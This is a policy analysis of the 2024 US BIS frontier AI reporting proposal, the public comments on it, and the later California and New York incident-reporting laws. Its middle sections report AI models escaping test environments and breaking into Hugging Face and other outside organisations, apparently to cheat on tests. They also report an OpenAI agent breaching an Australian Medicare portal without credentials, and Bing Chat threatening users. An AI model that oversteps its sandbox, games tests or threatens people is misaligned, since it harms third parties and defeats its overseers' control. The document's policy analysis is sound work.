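BIS's legal powers probably explain much of the defence language. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing national defence supplies, and officials can more easily use comments that fit their authority. Not every group adapted its case to that authority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2024) introduced itself to BIS as concerned with the challenges humanity may face if AI surpasses human intelligence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential earlier paper, had also presented the problem as one of public safety and concluded that self-regulation alone "will likely be insufficient".

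The reason for requiring reports affects who should see them. Officials have good reason to keep reports secret if the purpose is national defence, while a public safety purpose gives the people at risk a stronger claim to know what the reports contain. The later California and New York laws are closer to a public safety rationale, but they still made incident reports confidential.

### Danger before release

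The Future of Life Institute, citing unnamed AI experts, wrote that progress in AI capabilities is "uneven and unpredictable". It added that important changes could happen within days. IAPS also worried about sudden breakthroughs. The Center for AI Policy said that models could help people develop new pathogens, and that current systems already tended towards deception and seeking power.

Encode Justice cited a news story about an AI system that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours, though someone would still have to make them. Because the system was specialised, the group used it to argue that a model well below the proposed computing threshold could be as dangerous as one above it.

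In 2024, the case for this premise rested mostly on forecasts, but it is much stronger now, at least for cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a model had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the model used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, apparently to find information that would help it cheat on the test. Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

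These incidents show that a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Developers had been measuring their models' hacking skills for years, so the incidents are not evidence that capabilities appear suddenly. None seems to have injured anyone, and they provide little evidence about biological weapons, which several of the groups also feared.

### What only the developer can see

Encode Justice gave the most concrete example, citing a Wall Street Journal story that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before release. After further review, the team judged the model unsafe, although employees disagreed about the reason. Encode Justice calculated that under a quarterly reporting schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months.

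A single newspaper story with disputed details is modest evidence, but the public did apparently depend on a leak to learn about the episode. (The comment has some signs of haste. Its first footnote gives the executive order behind the rule the title of a 2020 order about COVID-19, and the Center for AI Policy got the order's number wrong. Both groups had only 30 days to respond.)

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives another example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. The behaviour was public, but Microsoft did not publish a report on the incident, so outsiders never learned which technical and management decisions had led to it.

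METR, a research non-profit, lists four models that it tested before their release, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). It tested them in partnership with the developers, who could have refused. METR told the bureau that the rule would give the government "critical visibility".

Victims may also notice an attack, as Hugging Face did when it detected the 2026 intrusion itself. But that warning comes after the harm has begun, and a model that could help make a pathogen would have no victims to raise the alarm while it was still inside a laboratory. This premise is probably the best supported of the five.

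### Reasons to keep quiet

The Center for AI Policy argued that commercial pressure may lead companies to release models without enough testing. The Future of Life Institute more directly addressed why companies might hide results. It said a company might mislead BIS intentionally or just prefer interpretations that suited its strategy, and that people who test a model may have a financial interest in its success.

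The institute also explained how an accurate report could still mislead. Suppose 100 biologists try to plan a weapon with a model's help, and on average the model makes them 10 per cent more effective than other methods would. The group could still include ten experts who gained 20 per cent and ten who gained nothing. The figures are hypothetical, but the point is a good one, because a single attacker can cause a catastrophe, so the average attacker doesn't matter much. The institute therefore wanted developers to hand over their raw test data.

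Casper and colleagues also argue that, without a duty to document dangers, companies will tend to avoid doing so for fear of lawsuits. They quote advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may become evidence against the company. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided in 1981, Ford lost partly because of what its staff had written about risks.

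This evidence comes mostly from other industries. Frontier developers also have reasons to disclose, such as their reputations and their published safety policies, and they have announced some embarrassing incidents themselves.

A reporting duty that covers only the tests a company has run can even strengthen the motive for silence, because the company can avoid a damaging report by not running the test. METR's suggested wording for the BIS rule would let companies do this, since it covered dangerous-capability tests "that the company has conducted".

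### Whether the report arrives in time

The groups disagreed about how quickly BIS needed to receive reports. The Center for AI Policy supported quarterly reports. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to report unexpected capabilities within a week, and IAPS, Encode Justice and MIRI (*Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC*, 2024) asked for a way for BIS to get reports between the quarterly dates.

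The Future of Life Institute calculated in a footnote how quickly the smallest computing cluster covered by the proposal could train a reportable model. At its full speed of 10^20 operations per second, the cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, but a developer could still start and finish a large training run between two quarterly reports.

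BIS had partly allowed for this by asking companies what they planned to do in the following six months. Officials would therefore usually have known that a training run was coming, but they might not have learned for months what it had produced.

Faster deadlines only help if the company has noticed the danger. Several groups, including IAPS and Palisade Research (in its *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting*), also wanted employees to be able to report directly to the government, which could reveal problems that managers hide but not those that nobody at the company has noticed.

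### Whether the authority can act

A report can prevent harm only if someone can act on it, and the comments give little detail about how that would happen. The Future of Life Institute said that extreme developments might call for "immediate scrutiny or action from BIS", but did not specify the action. The proposal would have amended BIS's regulations on industrial surveys, which let the agency collect information but not stop a training run or block a release.

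The Center for AI Policy accepted much of this objection. It warned that reporting was "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly", and said that only compulsory safety measures or clearer legal liability would change their incentives. IAPS suggested that BIS pass reports to other bodies, perhaps as a clearing house for safety information, which would help if one of those bodies had powers that BIS lacked.

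Some advocates think governments should ask for more than reports. In Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, critics of the industry called for bans on the worst uses of AI and for testing before deployment. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the federal government to screen frontier models before release and deny contracts to companies that failed, CNA reported. A government with that power could act on bad news about a model.

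Casper and colleagues instead argue that companies behave more carefully when they know that courts and the public may later read their records, so a duty to document can reduce risk before any official intervenes. This seems plausible for the test summaries that California makes developers publish, but it is less convincing for incident reports, because the state laws keep those from the public.

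Even officials with adequate powers may be too slow. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly asked AI companies to negotiate an independently verified safety pact. They said they still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, according to KTVU. Their doubt suggests that the last step of the argument is its weakest.

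### Reporting as a source of evidence

Another argument for reporting doesn't depend on an agency stopping anything. Casper and colleagues were responding to calls for "evidence-based AI policy". These calls had grown louder during the fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom said rules should rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, argued that policies involving a heavy commitment should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

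Casper and colleagues reply that this gets the order wrong for process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work with AI. They distinguish it from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI. In the food industry, for example, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label provides the missing information.

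Advocacy groups also argue that the existing evidence tends to understate risk, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. A record of safe operation does not rule out a disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger showed when it exploded after nine safe flights.

Their proposals include 15 measures for gathering evidence, most of which require some form of documentation. For example, developers would register their largest models, report on internal risk assessments and disclose serious incidents. In February 2025, before the state reporting laws, the researchers compared countries and found that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

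Advocacy groups respond to two objections. The first is that documentation is a burden. They answer that it is less burdensome than substantive rules and that the big developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that reports will lead to stricter regulation. They answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how democratic decisions are supposed to work.

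The distinction between the two kinds of rule is useful, and it is a better answer to the demand for proof than a prediction of disaster would be. But the researchers assert that the costs are "practically negligible" without measuring them, and they give no example of a reporting rule that produced the evidence for a later, better law. They also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Industries have used such calls in bad faith, but that doesn't establish whether a particular critic of SB 1047 did, and the researchers warn against treating the critics as a single group.

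California started with disclosure for much the same reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says the state still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Casper and colleagues wanted duties that apply regardless of the type of risk, whereas the state laws require reports of only a few extreme events, so evidence will accumulate slowly.

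### Compute as a sign of danger

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected to the proposal's computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Supporters of the rule mostly agreed that compute is a crude measure. Encode Justice expected that within five years, much smaller models would match the most advanced models of 2024, and the Center for AI Policy called compute an "interim and evolving threshold".

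Casper and colleagues defend the thresholds by arguing that mistakes in a reporting rule do little harm. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer fills in some unnecessary forms. They also think compute or cost may be the only workable test until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

That defence addresses only one of two possible mistakes. A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model that needed little compute, and then nobody files a report. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* describes alternatives from a California policy report, such as a model's score on tests of how well it finds software vulnerabilities, or its number of commercial users. A capability test would catch some small but dangerous models, but someone has to run it before knowing whether the law applies, while a developer knows its compute budget in advance.

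### Reports as a target for theft

Government records on every frontier model would interest foreign spies and criminals. To protect them, METR recommended encrypted email, strict access controls and defences against phishing, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. Neither group claimed that these ordinary precautions would make theft impossible.

The more useful the reports are, the greater the risk if they are stolen. The Future of Life Institute wanted raw data from biological tests, which could contain dangerous answers. METR proposed that BIS ask which recommended security measures a company had not adopted, but a thief could use that list to decide where to start. IAPS wanted wider sharing among agencies, which would create more places to steal the reports from.

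This is a good argument for collecting only what officials will use and for leaving the most hazardous material with the developer, where inspectors could examine it. It is a weaker argument against reporting in general, because most of what the state laws require, such as a description of an incident, would do little to help someone build a weapon.

### Present harms and voluntary standards

Some critics of the AI industry worry that a focus on safety and catastrophe serves the companies. Deepak P argues in *AI Safety* (2024) that the term "AI safety" can give harmful systems "a veneer of safety" and make the structural harm they cause seem normal. On this view, a developer could comply fully with a frontier reporting law while its products discriminate against job applicants.

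Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies use safety techniques to influence future rules. The paper builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how companies use technology to reduce the burden the law places on them, sometimes by designing a product to fall outside an existing rule. AI companies describe the science of testing models as immature, which suggests that legislators should wait. During the debate on SB 1047, for example, Anthropic said the immaturity of testing was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Meanwhile, the companies develop the tests, become the recognised experts and offer voluntary commitments in place of law.

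Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect people and weaken regulation at the same time. They do not claim that the techniques fail or that companies are insincere about them. They cite Casper and colleagues approvingly on how demands for evidence can delay regulation, so they do not oppose compulsory disclosure.

A legal duty to report differs from the voluntary standards that advocacy groups criticise, and companies have treated it differently. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticises the government for following industry expertise when it made voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, then notes that much of the industry fought hard against SB 1047's compulsory documentation and review. The objection to relying on industry expertise still applies in part to compulsory reporting where developers choose the tests and interpret the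 results, because their reports then pass the industry's own standards on to the regulator.

Attention to catastrophe could crowd out work on present harms, since legislators have limited time, but incident reports might also reveal everyday problems. Neither paper measures whether it does. Casper and colleagues can answer the crowding-out objection fairly well because the documentation they want would cover discrimination as well as weapons. Supporters of the state laws can't give the same answer, because those laws are specifically about catastrophe.

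### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia is a practical test of the argument. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password.

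Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a mailbox meant for security tips from the public.

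Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

If the California and New York laws had both covered the breach, and OpenAI had known enough on 12 August to trigger their deadlines, New York would have required a report within 72 hours, by 15 August, and California within 15 days, by 27 August. The email came 26 days after the first deadline and two weeks after the second.

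But the breach almost certainly falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident that the two laws share. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the provisions on stolen model weights and loss of control. A breach of aggregate statistics and file names also falls far short of a catastrophic harm. The remaining provision covers deception, and its exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not have excused OpenAI, because the agent was not in such a test. However, the provision covers only deception against the developer's own controls, and the agent got past the controls on an Australian government server. A lawyer could argue that it also evaded OpenAI's oversight, but the published account describes the agent as unwatched more than deceitful.

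*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In that attack, the model had escaped its test environment and broken into another company. A quieter intrusion into a statistics portal is therefore very unlikely to meet the threshold.

The confidential summaries of risk from internal use would not have revealed the breach sooner either. On a calendar-quarter schedule, the April to June summary would have covered a period when OpenAI did not know about the breach, and the next one was not due until after September. Companies also do not have to list every incident in these summaries.

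The definition is therefore a bigger problem than the deadline. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes the same point about EU law, arguing that the law's reporting duty can protect regulators from "unknown unknowns" only if "serious incident" is defined broadly enough.

A qualifying report would also have gone to state officials in California or New York, who controlled neither the Australian server nor the agent. Services Australia could at least repair its own system. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, then confirmed the flaw and shut down the portal on 15 September, five days after the email was sent. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was better placed to ask what the agent's behaviour meant, did not hear about it until 19 September.

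The longest delay came before any reporting deadline could have started, as 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed by 12 August. If OpenAI had noticed the breach immediately and told an authority within days, officials would have known before the Hugging Face intrusion became public in July that the company's agents could attack outside systems. They might have asked OpenAI to tighten its test environments, though no reporting law would have required it to do so.

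Australia's government wants stricter rules. Its assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report did not meet that standard, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language summary of Australian coverage. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would address the 54 days in which OpenAI had not documented the breach. California would also have to make such a breach reportable to shorten the 29 days that followed.

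## What each side asked to change in the 2024 US reporting proposal

BIS published its reporting proposal on 11 September 2024 and accepted comments until 11 October. The public could comment on the draft wording of a rule, unlike in the broader consultations on national AI strategy. The three trade associations discussed below mostly wanted fewer reports with less information in them, but none asked BIS to drop the rule. Groups worried about catastrophic risk wanted more detail and faster warnings.

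### What BIS proposed

The text in the Federal Register (2024) carried out part of an October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and non-profits counted as companies. A covered person had to report if they did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

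- train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, build or come into possession of a computing cluster with networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Its press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), likewise describes the rule's targets as the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers.

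Reporting would have worked like this:

1. On 15 January, April, July and October, the company emails BIS a list of the covered activities it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If a filing is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS needs an answer clarified, the company has seven days but can ask for more.
4. A company with no further activities confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, then stops.

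The quarterly email could be a few lines long. Companies would provide most of the information in their answers to BIS's questions, which would cover four topics: training activities and their security; who owns and holds a model's weights; the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws; and anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. BIS did not include the questions in the proposal.

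According to the proposal's preamble, companies would report on the past quarter as well as the next six months, but the operative sentence on the quarterly email mentions only planned activities. If a company started and finished an unplanned training run between two reporting dates, a lawyer could argue that the run never had to appear in an email.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to administer the Act and to study whether industry can support the national defence. The agency said it needed to know whether military suppliers would have access to advanced models, and whether those models were reliable and could withstand cyberattacks. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use models to develop weapons, the reason closest to the advocacy groups' concern with catastrophe.

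The proposal set no penalty of its own. The Act already makes it a crime to wilfully refuse such a demand, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the threat of prison might matter to its executives.

BIS had already used this power in January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Those companies had seen the kind of questions BIS might ask, which probably gave them and their trade associations an advantage over other commenters.

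### Who commented

At least 13 organisations commented on docket BIS-2024-0047. This sample includes only those that put their comments, a summary or a link on their own websites, so it doesn't show how many comments the docket received or their overall balance.

Three of the commenters in the sample represent businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) represents American business in general, but its comment belongs with those of the trade associations. CCIA, which submitted *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, represents internet, computer and telecommunications companies. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has nearly 400 members. Hugging Face (2024) is the only individual company in the sample.

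Seven respondents are non-profits concerned with AI safety: MIRI, METR, Encode Justice, IAPS, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and the Future of Life Institute. The institute's recommendations are in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024).

The other two comments are harder to classify as civil society or industry. The Center for Data Innovation, which submitted *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, is a non-profit think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies. Mozilla (2024) comes from a non-profit foundation that owns the company behind the Firefox browser and invests in AI start-ups. Civil society sent nine of the 13 comments if both count as civil society, and seven if both count as industry.

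The sample contains no frontier developer, civil liberties group or university. Some may have commented without publicising it. BIS accepted confidential submissions, though it also required a public version. Developers can comment through trade associations such as CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Civil liberties groups may have seen little reason to comment on a rule about defence and computing power.

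Most of the comments are dated the day of the deadline, so the two sides had no chance to answer each other. Comments from both industry and advocacy groups show signs of haste. For example, the comment from CCIA, an industry group, cites the wrong page of the Federal Register for the proposal.

### The requests compared

| Issue | Trade associations | AI safety groups | Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation |
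| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | U.S. Chamber of Commerce: annual. CCIA and SIIA: every six months or annual | Quarterly, with extra reports on sudden developments | No request |
| Thresholds | A consistent way to count compute | Regular review, probably with lower thresholds over time | Mozilla: review every six months. Center for Data Innovation: use performance instead of compute |
| Content | Essential data only | Raw test data, forecasts, emergency plans | Mozilla: training data, tests for bias and security flaws |
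| Confidentiality | U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA: exemption from freedom of information requests. CCIA and SIIA: a safer channel than email | Encryption, and sharing with selected agencies | Mozilla: share threat information with open-source developers |
| Open-source models | No request | No request from MIRI, METR, Chaudhry or Encode Justice | Guidance or adjusted duties |
| Legal authority | No challenge | Center for AI Policy: Congress should authorise the rule explicitly | No challenge |
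| Other sources of reports | No request | Employees, outside experts, chip sellers and cloud providers | No request |

### How often to report

BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. All three trade associations calculated that this came to 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and said the true figure would be much higher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce explained that each report would involve lawyers and the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, and forecast customer demand.

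That is plausible, but no association offered its own figure, even though the Chamber had surveyed its members. An agency can dismiss a general complaint about cost much more easily than a competing estimate. The Chamber also called 333 hours the maximum BIS expected for each company, but that figure comes from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies. With fewer companies, each would spend more time. For example, five companies would spend 1,000 hours each.

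Nobody outside BIS could properly check the estimate of 333 hours a year without the questionnaire. That estimate would give a company about 83 hours for each quarterly round. MIRI suggested that BIS request 31 items, including chip inventories, staff departures and the results of dangerous-capability tests. A company answering all of them every quarter would have less than three hours for each. If BIS had adopted MIRI's list, the associations would almost certainly have been right about the cost.

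SIIA added that frequent reports could be hard on start-ups. This is less convincing, because few start-ups can afford to train a model using 10^26 operations. CCIA made a better point about BIS's workload, since the agency would have to review a new set of reports every quarter.

The associations also asked whether companies would have to keep reporting on a cluster or model they had already reported. BIS partly answered this in the preamble, where it promised that a company with no changes could say so. But the operative text allowed a short confirmation only from companies with no covered activities. BIS could have fixed this mismatch with one sentence, without undermining the safety groups' aims.

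The safety groups that discussed the schedule mostly accepted quarterly reports, but they wanted to hear about some events sooner. They chose different events:

- Chaudhry wanted companies to report an unforeseen capability within a week of discovering it.
- Palisade Research asked for five days' notice of a major improvement with imminent implications for national defence.
- MIRI wanted about one business week's notice when a company decided on a large training run that its last report had not mentioned.
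- Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large run starts, and in the two weeks before a model's release.

MIRI's trigger would be the easiest to enforce, because a company knows when it has changed its training plans, but it has to judge whether a capability is "unforeseen" or an improvement is "major". MIRI also warned that under a fixed timetable, a developer could wait until just after a report to start a risky run.

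The two sides were closer on frequency than they appear in the table. MIRI preferred quarterly reports but objected only to intervals longer than six months, and CCIA and SIIA would have accepted six months. A twice-yearly schedule with prompt notice of surprises might have worked as a compromise, though none of the associations offered such notice.

#### One developer's year under three schedules

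Suppose a developer has just filed its 15 April report. In June it schedules a large training run to begin on 1 November.

Under quarterly reporting, a developer planning to start a training run on 1 November would list it in July and again in October, and would have 30 days to answer each set of questions from BIS. The January and April reports would cover the run's progress and any test results. With reports every April and October, the developer would list the run once before it began and describe what happened in the next report. With one report each April, BIS would learn of the run only after it had started, because the six-month planning window that begins on 15 April would end before 1 November. None of the associations proposed a longer window to match a longer gap between reports.

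A decision made on short notice is harder to detect, for example if the developer decides on 16 April to start a run that day. The table is based on the assumptions that reports cover both past and planned activity, as stated in the preamble, and that the cost is proportional to the number of reports.

| | Quarterly | Every six months | Annual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a year | 4 | 2 | 1 |
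| Staff hours a year, from BIS's estimate | 333 | 167 | 83 |
| Cost at an assumed $150 an hour | $50,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| BIS learns of the run planned for 1 November | 109 days before it starts | 17 days before | 165 days after |
| BIS learns of the run begun on 16 April | After 90 days | After 182 days | After 364 days |
| Answers due on that run, if BIS sends its questions the same day | After 120 days | After 212 days | After 394 days |

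CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions, which would add another 30 days to the last row. The savings are probably overstated, because an annual report would cover more than a quarterly one.

By BIS's figures, moving from quarterly to annual reports would save a company 250 hours a year, or about six weeks of one person's work, but the government could wait nine months longer to hear about an unplanned run. The Center for AI Policy was probably right that compliance would cost little compared with running these systems. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, quarterly reporting would cost about $500,000 a year. Reaching the 10^26-operation threshold would take about 69 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which would cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour.

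The burden may be better measured in engineers' time than in money, since the engineers who answer the questions could be the same people who test the model. That is a good reason to shorten the questionnaire, but a weak reason to wait a year for notice of a training run.

### Which models and clusters should count

CCIA and SIIA wanted companies to count operations in the same way, using principles from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. None of the trade associations asked BIS to raise the thresholds, but the counting method can affect whether a company has to report. BIS specified that one multiplication combined with one addition counts as two operations. A training run with 6 × 10^25 of these combined steps would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cross the threshold. If each step counted as one operation, the run would fall well below it.

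CCIA also wanted BIS to list activities that did not count as training. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training. MIRI wanted companies to report more about fine-tuning, because it can improve a model's abilities in a particular area with little extra computing power.

MIRI expected that BIS might have to lower the thresholds as training became more efficient. It cited research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model from October 2024 with one-eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and wouldn't have to report the new model.

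Encode Justice and Mozilla both proposed a review every six months, but for different reasons. Encode Justice thought small models could become as dangerous as large ones, while Mozilla worried that an outdated threshold would cover too many ordinary developers.

The Center for Data Innovation wanted to replace compute thresholds with performance thresholds. It argued that compute thresholds could miss powerful models that used little computing power, a concern similar to Encode Justice's. Performance thresholds might cover more models, so the proposal wasn't simply a request for less regulation. The center cited draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which recommended assessing risk by capability. But the center did not name a test or a passing score, so BIS had no alternative threshold to adopt.

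Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 operations a second might be a better cluster threshold, since a cluster just above the proposal's threshold could theoretically finish a reportable run in under 12 days. At 10^19 operations a second, the same run would take about 116 days, somewhat longer than a quarter.

He also wanted to use the executive order's definition of a cluster for a new registry of AI chips. That definition set a lower minimum network speed than BIS's, at 100 gigabits per second, but excluded clusters spread across several data centres.

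Encode Justice used part of its comment to ask what "primarily" meant in the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A model trained on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, would fit that description, but one trained on 200 units, 80 of them biological, would not, even though it had learned from more biological data. This is a flaw in the definition, but fixing it would not have changed the proposed rule, because BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey.

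### What the reports should contain

SIIA argued that too much data would make the reports less useful to BIS and wanted the survey limited to what national security required. CCIA asked for predictable surveys with only essential questions.

METR offered the most usable amendment from the safety groups because it rewrote the clause on red-team tests. BIS said in the preamble that it wanted results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but the operative text mentioned none of these, so METR added them. METR also corrected a phrase about measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", since a model that performs better on, for example, a test of helping someone build a biological weapon is less safe.

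METR also listed public tests that BIS could ask about, such as Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It suggested these tests for the survey rather than for the text of the rule, and expected newer tests to replace them over time.

Other safety groups wanted BIS to learn more about the people behind the results. Chaudhry asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. A model might look safe only because nobody on the test team knew enough biology to find the danger. Palisade Research wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter and wanted companies to forecast when dangerous capabilities would arrive. It also proposed a short summary that non-experts could understand, which would partly address SIIA's concern about too much data.

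MIRI asked whether companies could shut down their computing clusters in an emergency. It pointed to a fire at a French data centre, where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. BIS's four topics covered little about clusters beyond the security of training and model weights, so MIRI proposed adding a fifth.

SIIA wanted companies to have room to explain their answers. It said that asking whether a company had the right safeguards was often better than asking whether it would "pause" development, and that outside evaluators usually could not decide whether a model was fit for release. Some safeguards are in the product built on a model, and a yes-or-no question could miss them. But open-ended answers are harder to compare and make it easier for a company to avoid saying what would make it stop development.

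Mozilla mainly wanted BIS to ask about training data and tests for bias, partly to help the government deal with AI's effects on the economy and society. This would have made a rule about defence also cover present harms, but it fit poorly with the law BIS was using.

Commenters on both sides wanted a say in the questionnaire. CCIA asked the government to hold an open consultation on it and to work closely with industry, especially the companies likely to be covered. IAPS wanted companies, outside evaluators, civil society groups and public bodies to help develop the reporting standards. Whoever writes the questions decides much of what the government learns. SIIA wanted the requirements to match those being developed abroad, including the EU's code of practice, so that companies would not have to prepare the same information twice.

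### Confidentiality and sharing

The sides agreed most clearly that BIS should not collect sensitive information by ordinary email. METR and the Center for AI Policy wanted encryption, and CCIA and SIIA wanted a safer way to submit reports. SIIA suggested a portal like the one the US cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers. It warned that emailing an encrypted file and then its password is risky, because someone who breaks into the inbox may find both.

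The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA wanted BIS to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, while SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would do so. The proposal already gave companies much of this protection by applying the Defense Production Act's secrecy rule, which bars disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm the national defence. An explicit exemption would have reassured companies but probably wouldn't have changed much.

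The two sides disagreed more about who else in government should see the reports. SIIA wanted the information kept in an isolated environment with strict access controls. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would cover secret training methods and the location of model weights. The middle level would cover test results, which BIS could share with bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute, and the lowest would cover general information that posed little risk. IAPS suggested tagging reports so that BIS could send groups of them to the agencies that needed them.

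MIRI's levels could have met both concerns by protecting the information most useful to a thief without keeping test results from the officials best able to interpret them. MIRI also warned BIS not to collect too little data just because the data was sensitive.

### Open-source models

Mozilla gave the example of an American programmer who helps with an open-source AI project in their spare time. The project later crosses the threshold, but the programmer doesn't control it and may not know who started it. Mozilla asked BIS to explain what that person would have to report. The Center for Data Innovation asked BIS to adjust the duties, arguing that rules about who owns and possesses a model don't suit projects with many informal contributors.

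The operative text would have threatened volunteers less than these comments suggest. It applied to anyone who conducts a training run above 10^26 operations or obtains a very large cluster. 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. The organisation paying for those chips would be the obvious one to file the report.

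The objection to the question about who possesses the weights is stronger. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and the developer can't list those people or protect their copies from theft. BIS could have fixed this by asking developers of open models when and where they released the weights. The guidance Mozilla requested would have been enough for that, without an exemption.

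Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation differed from the safety groups and from each other. Mozilla praised BIS's work on the technical conditions because it would limit the burden on smaller organisations, while the center thought compute was the wrong basis for the rule.

### Reports from other people and companies

Several safety groups wanted BIS to hear from people other than the developer's management. Palisade Research gave the most detailed plan for a channel through which employees could report to BIS. A company could not punish someone for using the channel legitimately, and would have to confirm that its staff knew about it and that no confidentiality agreement would discourage them from using it. If BIS could not provide legal protection, Palisade still wanted an anonymous channel. This would help a worried engineer, though managers at a company with a small safety team might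 guess who had sent the report.

Chaudhry proposed checking developers' reports against information from the companies that sell and host their chips. Chip makers would report large sales, cloud companies would report the chips in their data centres, and both would check who their customers were. Within a year, sellers would also have to verify where chips were by measuring how long signals took to travel to them and back. MIRI wanted information on some cloud customers below the reporting threshold too, in case a developer was splitting its work to avoid the rule.

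These proposals would make it harder to hide a training run, but they would extend a rule for at most 15 companies to much of the AI chip trade. Chaudhry acknowledged that some of his further suggestions, such as security features built into chips, might exceed BIS's authority under the executive order.

### Whether BIS had the legal authority

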